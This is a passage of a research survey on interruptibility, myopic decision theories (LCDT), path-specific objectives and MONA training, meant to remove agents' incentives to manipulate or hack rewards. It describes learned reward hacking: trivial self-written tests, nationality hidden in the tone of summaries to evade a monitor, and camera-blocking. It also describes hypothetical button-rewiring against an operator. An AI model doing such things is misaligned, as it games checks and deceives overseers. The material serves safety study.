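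Leike and colleagues attributed the contrast to whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of a different one. Langlois and Everitt showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) that this distinction doesn't predict the behaviour. SARSA is on-policy, but one way of extending it to modified actions gives the same result as Q-learning.

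### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt's model adds one element to a Markov decision process, a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which gives the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary decision process, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. For the delivery robot in the corridor, the probability of going on is half of what its policy specifies. The function can also depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who inspects the program before letting it act. Faulty motors and damage to the agent fit the model too.

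An agent might respond to modifications by steering towards states where they reduce its reward less, as the delivery robot does by taking the detour. Langlois and Everitt call a reason to do this an adversarial state incentive. Or the agent might adapt its current action or its policy so that it loses less immediate reward to the modification. They call a reason to do this an adversarial policy incentive. Kenton and colleagues later redrew the model so that each decision affects the next state only through a separate variable for the executed action. The new version makes clear that the agent sees the state when it chooses, but not whether an override is coming.

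Langlois and Everitt then worked out what each objective leads to in the limit:

| Algorithm | Next action assumed in the target | Policy is optimal for | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | The problem without modifications | No | No |
| Virtual SARSA | One drawn from the agent's policy | The problem without modifications | No | No |
| Empirical SARSA | The one executed | Neither problem in general | Possible | No |
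| Evolution strategies | None; compares total rewards of whole policies | The problem with modifications | Possible | Possible |

The result for Q-learning follows almost at once from its target. In the limit, the entries satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

and $P_A$ doesn't appear anywhere in this equation. The solution is therefore the same whatever the supervisor does, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This extends the 2016 result to modifications that depend on the policy. Virtual SARSA, which uses the same kind of target as Safe Sarsa, converges to the same values if its policy also becomes greedy.

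Empirical SARSA accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. Its entry for an action gives the value of that action once executed, and it picks the action with the highest entry, ignoring the possibility that the supervisor will replace that action.

Empirical SARSA sometimes has no policy to converge to. In Langlois and Everitt's example, the first action gives a reward of 2 and the second a reward of −2, and either ends the episode. The third gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. If the policy is certain to take the third action, the supervisor substitutes the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, under a policy that always takes the first action, the third is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. This is more than 2, so the agent should switch to the third. But under a policy that always takes the third, that action is worth only $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, so the agent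 should switch back. A policy that mixes the two isn't stable either, because the third action then still has the higher value.

### What the agents learned

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a task with a flawed reward function. The agent chooses between a real task and a simulation of it, but ends up in the one it didn't choose 10% of the time. In the real task, completing the task as intended gives a reward of 2, and exploiting the flaw gives 3. In the simulation, these rewards are 0 and 1. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort the real task, which gives a reward of −3.

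Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs of 10 million steps. The average rewards below follow from the task's payoffs and the 10% chance of ending up in the other task.

| Policy | Task chosen | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Real | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | 0.6 |
| Intended behaviour | Real | 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | 2.7 |

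Q-learning and both versions of SARSA started with the intended behaviour only because of how the program broke ties, and then learned policies that earned less. All three learned to attempt the exploit in both tasks. The supervisor caught Q-learning and virtual SARSA every time. Empirical SARSA chose the simulation because its estimate for the real task included the forced abort. Evolution strategies needed far more training data but found the policy with the highest reward, which exploited the flaw despite the supervisor's check.

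Langlois and Everitt considered Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably the best of the four algorithms here, because when they fail, their low reward makes it easy for the supervisor to notice that the reward function is wrong.

The algorithms also behaved differently in two grids that Langlois and Everitt modified slightly from Leike and colleagues. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical SARSA and evolution strategies did the reverse. In the off-switch grid, some runs of virtual SARSA alternated between the two behaviors, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

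An agent can behave well in both grids if its designers choose which action it records in each. If it records the action it chose before the whisky changed it, the drunkenness becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the flask. This works only if the modification depends only on the state and the policy's choice in that state, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who checks how the agent behaves in other states.

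A further test had only one step, so there was no later action to value. Three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the environment executed each with probability proportional to $e^{-3\pi(a)}$, so the actions the policy was least likely to choose were the most likely to be executed. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always chose the first action, and their average reward was −0.46. Evolution strategies mostly chose the third and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, split its choices almost evenly between the first two and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt do not explain REINFORCE's behaviour.

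Orseau and Armstrong had also left the question open for such methods. In a partial analysis, *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) finds that a step contributes nothing to the policy gradient when an override fully determines the action. The policy may therefore remain unreliable in the states where people intervene most. But an earlier step can still get credit for rewards that come after the override, which may be why A2C learned to use the button.

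### Interventions in newer research

The 2016 and 2021 proofs mainly cover small problems in which the agent can keep a separate entry for every state and action, and the 2017 tests used neural networks that were small by current standards. Researchers don't seem to have repeated the comparison between Q-learning and SARSA on current systems. Tests of those systems mostly examine behaviour. For example, *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into recorded tasks to see whether an agent complies, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule.

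In robotics, researchers often want the opposite of safe interruptibility. According to *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a common approach is to train policies to avoid interventions, on the assumption that people intervene when a robot behaves badly. That assumption fails for the warehouse robot, which had done nothing wrong by being outside in the rain. Even where the assumption holds, interventions may provide too little information about the task. In one of the paper's tests, a supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground altogether. When the training also kept the policy close to an earlier, partly competent one, the lander touched down.

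A robot can also learn to seek interventions. *Q-OIL* (2026) adds a bonus to the reward when a person corrects the robot, so that it explores the corrected behaviour. If a single table or network held all the values, the bonus would spread back to earlier steps and reinforce whatever the robot did to trigger the correction. *Q-OIL* prevents this by taking the value of the next step from a second critic trained only on the task reward. Like Safe Sarsa, this changes the next-step value in the target.

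Similar methods have been used to train models that generate text, but with a different aim. In *MInTRL* (2026), a judge replaces parts of a model's output during reinforcement learning. Task performance was best when the judge wrote roughly 2–4% of the tokens (the small units of text that a model produces). The experiment did not measure whether the model learned to avoid the judge.

Other proposals change the reward instead of the next-step value. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in gridworlds to be neutral about how long an episode lasts. The agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness.

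Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the 2016 approach works only if the states leave out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. His alternative lets the agent refuse a change without penalty. It then rewards every action as if the agent had refused, with a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. For the delivery robot, the short route would be worth $1 + \delta$ if the robot accepted the stop and 1 if it refused, while the detour would be worth at most $0.8 + \delta$. The robot would take the short route and accept the stop, even if it could predict the supervisor's behaviour. Hudson tested the method in gridworlds and, using only prompts, in language models.

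## An agent that plans as if it could not influence other decisions

The Q-learning robot ignored its supervisor because its update rule left interventions out of the value of the next step. A designer can go further and give an agent a planning procedure that leaves out its influence on everyone's decisions, including its own later ones. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed such a procedure in the Alignment Forum post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). They wanted to rule out deception but thought it too hard to define exactly, so they looked for a broader property that would exclude it. Deceiving people usually helps an agent only if it changes what they decide, so an agent that plans as if their decisions were already settled would expect no such benefit.

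### Cutting the last link

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. "Lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT) does the same after altering the causal model:

1. Start from a causal diagram that marks which nodes are decisions, whether people or machines make them.
2. Find every directed path from the current decision to another decision, including the agent's own later ones, and cut the last link of each path.
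3. Give each decision that lost a link a fixed probability distribution. This comes from averaging over a prior, which is a set of probabilities for what the agent itself will do.
4. Choose the option with the highest expected utility in the altered diagram.

The cuts apply only while the agent is choosing. At other times it can learn and use an accurate model of how people respond to it.

With one later decision $D'$, the change is easy to write down. Let $u(d, d')$ be the expected reward when the current decision is $d$ and the later one is $d'$, and let $P(d' \mid \text{do}(d))$ be the probability of $d'$ if the agent chooses $d$. CDT maximises

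$$V_{\text{CDT}}(d) = \sum_{d'} P(d' \mid \text{do}(d))\,u(d,d').$$

LCDT replaces the first factor with one that doesn't depend on $d$:

$$V_{\text{LCDT}}(d) = \sum_{d'} \bar P(d')\,u(d,d'), \qquad \bar P(d') = \sum_{\tilde d} \rho(\tilde d)\,P(d' \mid \text{do}(\tilde d)),$$

where $\rho$ is the agent's prior over its own current options.

Three of Pfeffer and Gal's four reasoning patterns, including manipulation, require a directed path from one player's decision to another's. LCDT cuts that path, which leaves only the fourth pattern, direct effect. If no other decision is downstream, LCDT agrees with CDT. For example, a footballer taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who dives at the same moment would choose the same corner under either theory.

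### When the prior matters

Suppose a robot wants to get into a room, and someone inside opens the door whenever they see the robot coming. Going to the door is worth 1 if the person opens it and 0 otherwise. A detour through another entrance is always worth 0.4. A CDT robot goes to the door and gets 1.

An LCDT robot cuts the link from its route to the person's decision. If its prior gives probability $\rho$ to going to the door, it expects the person to open the door with probability $\rho$ whichever way it goes. Going to the door then has an expected reward of $\rho$, so the robot goes there only if $\rho$ is above 0.4. A prior based on the robot's past behaviour would reinforce itself, because a robot that had usually taken the detour would expect to find the door shut and so would take the detour again.

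Shimi and Hubinger give two conditions for the prior to affect the choice. The agent must be able to influence some later variable along a path with no other agent on it, and an agent downstream of the decision must influence the same variable. Both hold here, because the robot's reward depends on its route and on the person. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If the reward is a sum $f(d) + g(d')$, the prior adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which is best. The prior matters only when the value of the agent's action depends on the later decision.

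The prior also determines whether the agent makes long-term plans. LCDT cuts the links from the current decision to the agent's own later decisions, but the agent can still take the first step of a plan if its prior makes the next step likely. Shimi and Hubinger's example is an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to continue. Steven Byrnes suggested in a comment that a prior that the agent does nothing after the current action would prevent such plans, but he worried that it would also prevent useful preparation, such as gathering background knowledge.

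Alice's tree shows why this matters for safety. Suppose Alice uses LCDT, and her prior is that she won't poison the tree but is as likely as not to build the patio. She then expects Bob not to call a doctor even if she poisons the tree. Poisoning it appears to be worth $0.5 \times 26 - 10 = 3$, compared with $0.5 \times (-10) = -5$ for leaving it alone, so she poisons it. In fact, she loses 10 because of Bob's response, which she would have foreseen using CDT. Cutting the link removes her reason to manipulate Bob, but also the deterrent effect of his response. If her prior were that she would never build the patio, she would expect only a loss from poisoning the tree and would leave it alone.

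### Losing early rounds on purpose

Iterated imitation is the problem that best separates LCDT from CDT. An agent and a human play $N$ rounds, each choosing one of two actions per round. In the first $N-1$ rounds, the agent knows what the human will choose and earns 1 for choosing the same. In the last round, the human copies the agent's last action if the agent failed to match in every earlier round, and otherwise chooses at random. A match in the last round earns a larger reward, $V$.

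An agent that matches in every early round expects $(N-1) + V/2$. One that fails every early round gets $V$ for certain. Failing is therefore better whenever

$$V > 2(N-1).$$

Take five rounds and, for illustration, a last reward of 20:

| Early rounds the agent fails | Reward from early rounds | Expected reward from last round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
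| 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A CDT agent fails all four. It does this to make the last round easy, but someone watching the early rounds would think it was bad at imitation.

An LCDT agent making its first choice cuts the links from that choice to its own later choices and to the human's last one. The expected value of the last round therefore doesn't depend on the first choice, so the agent compares 1 for matching with 0 for not matching, and matches. The same reasoning applies in the next three rounds. In the last round the human chooses at random, so either action has an expected value of 10. The agent behaves as Shimi and Hubinger wanted, but its expected total is 14, which is 6 less than it could have got.

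This works only if the cuts are complete. Shimi and Hubinger considered weaker theories, LCDT[$N$], which cut a path only after it has passed through $N$ other decisions. LCDT[0] is LCDT itself, and the theories approach CDT as $N$ grows. Even LCDT[1] fails the early rounds, because each early choice has a direct link to the human's last choice.

Another test problem concerns an agent that can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer checks its action, or in deployment, where nobody does. In the smallest version there is one stage of each. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while cooperating leads on to deployment. Defecting there earns 4, and cooperating earns 0. The agent has to use the same probability of defecting, $p$, at both stages, so it expects

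$$p + (1-p)\,4p = 5p - 4p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 5/8$. (Shimi and Hubinger give a probability of 1/3, which is the answer for the payoffs in the standard version of this puzzle, the absent-minded driver.) The best plan thus cooperates some of the time in order to reach deployment and defect there.

An LCDT agent cuts the link to the overseer and concludes that nothing it does in training matters. Defecting is better in deployment, so the agent always defects, including in training, where the overseer can see it. This is intended. According to Hubinger, the point is that an agent that would defect in deployment also defects in training, so its developers can find and correct the problem. LCDT isn't supposed to give an agent good aims.

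Limiting how far ahead an agent plans is another way to make it myopic, but Shimi and Hubinger didn't see how to choose the limit. If it is too short the agent is useless, and if it is too long the agent can still deceive. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) describes a further difficulty. Each agent in a sequence can press a button that costs it something and gives its successor more. An agent that assumes its predecessors reason as it does may conclude that if it presses, they will have pressed too, which leaves it 9 better off. It then acts for the benefit of later agents although it cares only about its own reward. An LCDT agent wouldn't press the button, since it treats its predecessors' choices as fixed, as a CDT agent does. (Designers can also remove later rewards in training, which the next section covers.)

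### Approval by a person

LCDT gives up a great deal when a person's judgement is the route to the reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, a person looks at the choice, and the agent earns 1 if the person approves and 0 if not. The person approves only of the first action. The diagram is

$$\text{Action} \to \text{Person's approval} \to \text{Reward}.$$

A CDT agent takes the first action and earns 1. An LCDT agent cuts the first arrow, so if its prior gives each action probability 0.5, it expects approval half the time whatever it does. It is then indifferent between the actions, even though it may know exactly what the person wants. If it chooses at random, it earns 0.5 on average.

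LCDT takes the right action if a program calculates the reward directly by comparing the action with the one the person wants, because no decision then lies on the path from action to reward. Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar designs, likewise wrote in a comment on the LCDT post that an LCDT agent rates all policies equally when a person in the environment supplies the reward signal, but may perform very well when a sensor supplies it. With a sensor, the agent also has much less reason to manipulate bystanders.

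The robot at the door has the same difficulty if it can only ask. Saying "please open the door" affects its reward only through the person's decision, so the robot values asking and staying silent equally. If asking takes any effort, the robot stays silent. Shimi and Hubinger accept that an LCDT agent can't even ask someone to open a door.

They think LCDT could still be useful for imitation. In the simplest case, a human takes one of two actions with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, and the agent earns 1 for matching. The human's choice isn't downstream of the agent's, so LCDT cuts no causal links and picks the more likely action. They have in mind an agent that imitates HCH, an idealised person who can pass parts of a question to copies of themselves, who can do the same. A CDT agent that could alter its own model of HCH might make the model give the same answer every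 time, because that would be easy to match. An LCDT agent assumes it can't influence the people in the model, so it has no reason to alter them.

### Changing what an action does

LCDT stops an agent from planning to change another's decision, but not from changing what that decision brings about. Joe Collman raised this in the comments on the LCDT post, with the example of two buttons. Suppose an agent wants a machine to keep running and expects its operator to press "stop" with probability 0.9 and "continue" otherwise. If the agent swaps the wires behind the buttons, it expects the machine to keep running with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. The path is

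$$\text{Agent's action} \to \text{Wiring} \to \text{Machine} \leftarrow \text{Operator's decision}.$$

The agent's path to the machine contains no other decision, so LCDT leaves that path in place. Knowing what the operator will probably do makes the swap more valuable.

Shimi replied that he hadn't thought of this case. His first reaction was to class it as open misbehaviour rather than deception, because the agent assumes that nothing it does can affect the operator and so has no reason to hide the new wiring. Collman agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide the change, but said it has no reason to reveal it either. If developers correct only the swaps they notice, training could leave the ones they miss.

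Collman's answer seems stronger, because the argument for LCDT depends on developers seeing misbehaviour in training, and they can miss misbehaviour that the agent doesn't conceal. The operator in this example gets the opposite of what they chose, which is as bad for them as being lied to about which button to press.

### Which nodes count as agents

The first step of the procedure assumes that someone has already marked the decisions in the diagram, as is the case in the test problems. An agent that learns its own model of the world has to identify the decisions itself, and a mistake can restore the incentive that LCDT was meant to remove.

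In the diagram $D \to D' \to R$, the gain that LCDT assigns to choosing 1 depends on whether $D'$ is classified as an agent or a copying device, even though the two can behave identically. Choosing 1 gains one unit if $D'$ is a copying device, but nothing if it is an agent, because LCDT then cuts the arrow from $D$ to $D'$.

Shimi and Hubinger say that all the guarantees disappear when the labels are wrong. For example, an LCDT agent might model a person as a mechanism with many parts, none of which counts as an agent, and then be willing to deceive that person. One commenter imagined an LCDT agent that accepted it could never influence other agents but had found useful inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets". Another pointed out that someone could run a thousand simulated copies of the LCDT agent and use a very simple program to reward them for a particular action. An agent that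 thought it might be one of the copies would have a reason to take that action, and nobody would label the program an agent.

Shimi and Hubinger hope that learned models will include the concept of an agent anyway, because much of the text people write relies on it. They also suggest training the system to imitate how people attribute agency, since people tend to see agents where there are none. Labelling too many things as agents is the safer error for preventing manipulation, though it limits what the LCDT agent can do, since a robot that mistook a door for an agent couldn't plan to open it.

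Holtman also noted that a single node in a learned model may represent a large part of the world, such as a factory's vases, conveyor belts and workers. Someone would have to split the node before deciding which links to cut. He thought even imperfect labels would suppress some forms of manipulation.

### Planning with an incoherent model

Collman's other main objection is that the altered diagram can describe an impossible situation. Suppose someone is flying a kite and an LCDT agent considers burning it. The agent's prior gives a 10% chance that it will burn the kite, so it assigns a 90% chance to the person still having a kite to steer left or right. It has to keep that 90% figure even when it works out what happens if it does burn the kite. In its model, the kite then no longer exists, but the person is probably still flying it.

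Collman argued that almost any action with real consequences changes what somebody can do later, so an LCDT agent must either assume that its actions do nothing or plan with a model that contradicts itself. Holtman preferred to call the model "weird" rather than "incoherent", because a causal model always produces a score for each action. In this model, the person goes through the motions of flying a kite that isn't there. He agreed that a bad model may lead to bad decisions, but added that designers may be able to choose errors that remove a dangerous incentive and leave the agent good at its job.

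Hubinger accepted the incoherence, since it arises only when the agent chooses and doesn't affect what the agent learns, and he asked what harm it would do. Collman suggested that an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its later self will give the same output regardless. More generally, it might accept arbitrarily bad effects on other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that the agent would do these things in training, where developers could correct them. An agent whose only objective is to match HCH also has no such gains to pursue, because the match between the two outputs is the only reward it can affect.

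An LCDT agent's choice can depend on how somebody draws the diagram. If an arrow runs directly from "delete myself" to "free memory", deletion looks useful to the agent. If the path runs through the later self, LCDT cuts it and deletion looks pointless. Both diagrams describe the same facts, and CDT would give the same answer for both. Collman considered a rule that would route every effect on other agents' options through a node that counts as part of an agent. That would make the model coherent, but the LCDT agent would then think most of its actions did almost nothing.

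Restricting LCDT to imitation doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. To predict HCH efficiently, the agent may need to run a simulation with parts that are agents. It would then misjudge the effect of any adjustment that works through those parts. Hubinger called this a real concern. He thought simulating HCH without creating any agents would be safer but might be impossible to do efficiently.

### Removing fewer links

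Holtman describes LCDT as a form of counterfactual planning, his own approach. A counterfactual planner builds a model that deliberately differs from the real world, finds the best action in that model and takes the same action in reality. His main designs change a different part of the model than LCDT does. They describe the agent's own computer as running different software but leave the outside world as it is.

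Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes one agent with an input terminal through which people can update its reward function. Like the TI-ignoring agent, it plans as if its later actions would serve its present reward function whatever people type. Its planning leaves out the terminal's effect on those actions, so the agent has no reason to control the terminal in order to influence them.

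This agent can still ask someone to open a door, because the link from its request to that person's decision remains. It can also make plans with many steps. It can't prepare for updates to its reward function, but it can still manipulate people for other purposes, such as lying to get the door opened. Holtman considers his planning worlds more coherent than those of LCDT, because a computer running different software is easier to imagine than a person flying a kite that has burned.

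He also contrasts LCDT with counterfactual oracles, which answer questions assuming that nobody will read the answers. LCDT cuts the last link in a chain that leads to a human decision, while a counterfactual oracle cuts the first link.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) lets the designer choose what the agent shouldn't use as a means. The designer names a sensitive variable $Z$, such as a user's political opinions, and a baseline action $d_0$. The agent then maximises

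$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{d,\,Z_{d_0}}\right],$$

the expected reward if it takes action $d$ but $Z$ has the value it would have had under $d_0$. Every path from the decision to the reward through $Z$ then contributes nothing, while all the others count as usual.

Suppose a recommender can show a neutral or an extreme article, with the neutral one as the baseline. The extreme article gets fewer clicks today but shifts the reader's opinions, which leads to more clicks tomorrow. With illustrative numbers:

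| Article | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Ordinary total | Total with opinions held at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Extreme | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

An ordinary recommender shows the extreme article. With the path-specific objective, it shows the neutral one and gives up 0.2 clicks.

Under this objective, the recommender can still change the reader's opinions as a side effect. If the extreme article got 0.6 clicks today, its path-specific total would be 1.1, so the recommender would show it and the reader's opinions would shift. The objective gives the recommender no incentive to cause or prevent that shift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for variables that are hard to change by accident.

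LCDT is close to a special case of this method, in which every other decision downstream is a sensitive variable and the agent's prior takes the place of the baseline action. The three proposals differ mainly in how much influence they remove:

| Proposal | Links or paths removed | What the designer must supply | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCDT | The last link to every other decision, including the agent's own later ones | Labels for all agents, and a prior | Asking for help, learning from approval, most plans that rely on later decisions |
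| Counterfactual planning with an input terminal | From the terminal to the agent's later actions | A model of the agent's own computer with different software | Preparing for updates to the reward function |
| Path-specific objectives | All paths to the reward through a chosen variable | The sensitive variable, a baseline action and a causal model | Any reward that depends on changing that variable |

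A path-specific objective can let the robot ask for the door to be opened while giving it no reason to change, say, how much the person trusts robots, but the designer has to think of trust in advance. With LCDT, the designer doesn't have to list the kinds of influence to rule out, because LCDT covers every way of influencing a decision, including ways nobody has thought of, as long as the decider is labelled correctly. This also means that a robot using LCDT can't plan to get the door opened by asking.

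## Training in which later rewards do not reach earlier steps

An LCDT agent ignores its influence on other decisions when it plans. Developers can instead remove part of that influence through training, by never crediting an action with the rewards that later actions earn. Unlike LCDT, this doesn't require anyone to label which parts of the world are agents.

Take a task with two steps. At the first step, the agent can make a preparation that costs it 0.1. This lets the second step collect a reward of 1 that the designers never meant to give. If the agent skips the preparation, both steps earn 0. The path is

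$$A_1 \to S_2 \to A_2 \to R_2,$$

where $S_2$ is the situation that the first action leaves behind. A learning algorithm tries actions and makes each one more or less likely according to the credit it assigns:

| Credit for the first step | If the agent prepares | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward of both steps | −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 | 0 |
| Reward of the first step only | −0.1 | 0 |

Training on the total reward reinforces the preparation, while training each step only on its own reward discourages it, even if the agent has tried the whole sequence and received the reward of 1. The second step still gets full credit for that reward, so the agent will collect it if something else has done the preparation.

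This kind of training is called myopic. It also discourages useful preparation, such as reading the manual before repairing a machine, so the agent needs some other reason to prepare.

### Adding an overseer's judgement

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed that an overseer should supply that reason. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In state $s_i$, training favours the action $a$ that maximises

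$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the later rewards instead of an approval term.

Suppose reading the manual has a reward of −0.1 and lets the agent earn an intended reward of 1 at the next step. An overseer who sees why this is useful might give it an approval of 0.8, for a total of 0.7. Preparing for the unintended reward also has a reward of −0.1, but it looks pointless to the same overseer, who gives it an approval of 0, so its total is −0.1. The total is negative even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as they see no reason to approve of the preparation.

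An agent is reward hacking when it gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if at least two of its steps were necessary and neither was sufficient alone. MONA addresses only multi-step hacks, so it does not stop an agent from flattering a user to get a good rating, which takes one step.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has a path to every later reward, so by the single-decision criterion the agent can have an incentive to control every later state. Under MONA, the only utilities for action $a_i$ are its own immediate reward and approval, so the agent can have an incentive to control those and the current state, but no later state or reward. Because the incentive to control the approval remains, the agent still gains by making the overseer think well of an action.

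Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the next state's value under the expert's policy.

But both results measure performance by the environment's own reward, and the method is meant for cases where that reward is flawed. In the two-step example, an overseer who correctly predicted the unintended reward and approved of it would give the preparation a score of 1, making its total 0.9, as in ordinary training. The approval therefore has to reflect what the designers want, which may differ from what the reward function rewards.

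### Tests that are easy to pass

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) received a programming problem in plain English. It wrote ten test cases, then code to solve the problem. A second copy of the model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The code earned a reward for the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length.

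Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards. The judge's score served as the approval, and MONA simply didn't pass the code's reward back to the test-writing step. The judge's score had a tenth of the weight of the code's reward. With illustrative scores, and leaving out the length penalty, the incentives look like this:

| Tests | Judge's score after weighting | Reward for the code | Total |
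|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Ten copies of one easy test | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because it credits test-writing with the total reward. MONA credits test-writing only with the judge's score, which favours the varied tests.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times on a set of 649 training problems. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it wrote code that returned its input unchanged and tested it only on a list that was already in order. Later it settled on code that always returned the same constant. The MONA learner wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither learner had seen.

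Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected how the model explored and learned.

Filan (2025) raised a more basic doubt in an interview with David Lindner, who worked on the experiment. A trivial test can be correct, so if the judge scored only correctness, both rows of the table would have 0.10 in the second column, and MONA would have no reason to avoid the easy tests. Lindner replied that the judge probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, and that this was probably the main reason the hack didn't appear. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, but Lindner expected MONA to avoid the hack even then, because the model wouldn't start out writing trivial tests and nothing would push it towards them. Filan was less sure, since trivial tests are the shortest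 and simplest to write.

Lindner's defence of the judge is reasonable, because a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. But Filan's point limits what we can conclude from the experiment. Cutting off the later reward makes the agent indifferent to the hack, so something else has to make the hack's first step look worse than the alternative. Here that was probably a preference the judge had without being given instructions.

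In some runs, the model also used a one-step hack, writing code that listed each test input with its expected output instead of solving the problem. The length penalty cancelled any gain in reward from this.

### A summary that hides information

The second experiment gave the agent a reason to pass a secret message to its own later decision. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one.

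The applications were synthetic. Whether income exceeded expenses predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore earn at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

on average, while one that used it could earn 1.

Over five runs of each method, MONA earned a reward close to 0.4, and ordinary reinforcement learning earned far more. The monitor detected almost nothing in either case, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether nationality explained the difference in reward, the researchers changed it in each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The reward for ordinary reinforcement learning fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed.

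The ordinary learner had encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, the income was \$61,468 and the expenses were \$61,113. The summary for the Welsh applicant, whom the rule in the data favoured, presented these figures as a good sign, while the summary for the English applicant included a warning that very little money was left over.

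Farquhar and colleagues then tried calculating the approval in a way that may seem safer. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval. The hack came back. The path was

$$\text{Summary} \to \text{Frozen model's decision} \to \text{Approval}.$$

The frozen model couldn't learn a code, but it already responded to tone, and the agent learned to use that response. A fixed rule on the path is enough to create an incentive, as with the device that copies its input in the simplest two-decision example.

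Even with ordinary training, the hack began in much the same way. Early in training, the agent's summaries influenced an untrained decider about as well as they influenced the agent. Later, the agent became better than the untrained decider at reading its own summaries, so the summary and decision steps had begun to coordinate.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a 4 × 4 gridworld with a longer sequence of steps. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

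The researchers worked out the best policy for the intended task. They used its expected future reward as the approval, sometimes adding random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They then varied how many steps of reward the training took into account, from one (MONA) to all 50 in the episode.

With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. With noisy approval, a one-step horizon was often too short for the agent to complete the task, but an intermediate horizon gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the horizon could be longer before the agent started doing it. Designers usually won't know how many steps a hack takes, so they can't just choose the longest safe horizon.

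A longer horizon isn't always more effective, either. In another small example from the paper, a learner that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91 because it pursues a reward that comes just before a large loss.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO, a common algorithm for training neural networks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from their released data:

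| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

To test whether MONA avoided the hack only because the agent never happened to try it, the researchers started some runs from a policy that always blocked the camera. With MONA, the agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch. This is the clearest evidence that the method changes the incentive as well as what the agent explores.

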